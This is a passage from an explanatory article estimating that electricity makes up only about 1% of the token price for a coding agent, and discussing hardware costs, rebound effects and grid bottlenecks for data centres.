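Electricity is a smaller share of the token price for a coding agent. Couch used $15 to $20 worth of tokens and an estimated 1.3 kWh of electricity on a typical day. At the average US household price of 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost 21 cents, or 1.1–1.4% of the token price. Large data centres often pay less for electricity than households, which would make the share even smaller.

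This percentage comes from Couch's assumption that each type of token uses energy in proportion to its price, more than from the logs. Under that assumption, a dollar of Claude Opus 4.5 tokens uses about 78 Wh, whatever the mix of token types. That is slightly more than a desktop uses in an hour and costs about 1.3 cents at household prices. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token input, a dollar of tokens would use about 40 Wh, which costs 0.7 cents. Even if the tokens used five times as much energy as Couch estimated, electricity would be less than 7% of their price.

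The token price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff, research and any profit, so electricity makes up a smaller share of the price than of the cost of running the servers. The IEA says that the biggest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026. By comparison, electricity for all the world's data centres would have cost about $80 billion in 2025 at the US household price. The comparison is rough because much of the new equipment will run for years, but it suggests that hardware is the main cost of AI, as it is of personal computers.

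Electricity's small share of the price of a token helps explain how rebound might work. If that share is about 1%, halving the energy per token can lower the price by only about half a percent. A chip that does twice the work in the same time can lower the price much more, because the operator needs half as many chips. A change in the electricity price alone would therefore have little effect on AI use.

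Households have a similarly weak incentive to save electricity. Electricity for a desktop and monitor costs about 1.1 cents per hour of active use and about $48 per year. Few people would change how they use a computer to save part of that. Couch would spend about $48 on tokens in about three days.

A shortage of electricity can still limit AI. Kauf lists grid connections, transformers and gas turbines among the bottlenecks that can delay data centres for years. Some US developers are building gas power plants on site instead of waiting for a connection. According to the IEA, a reliable supply from such plants requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs.
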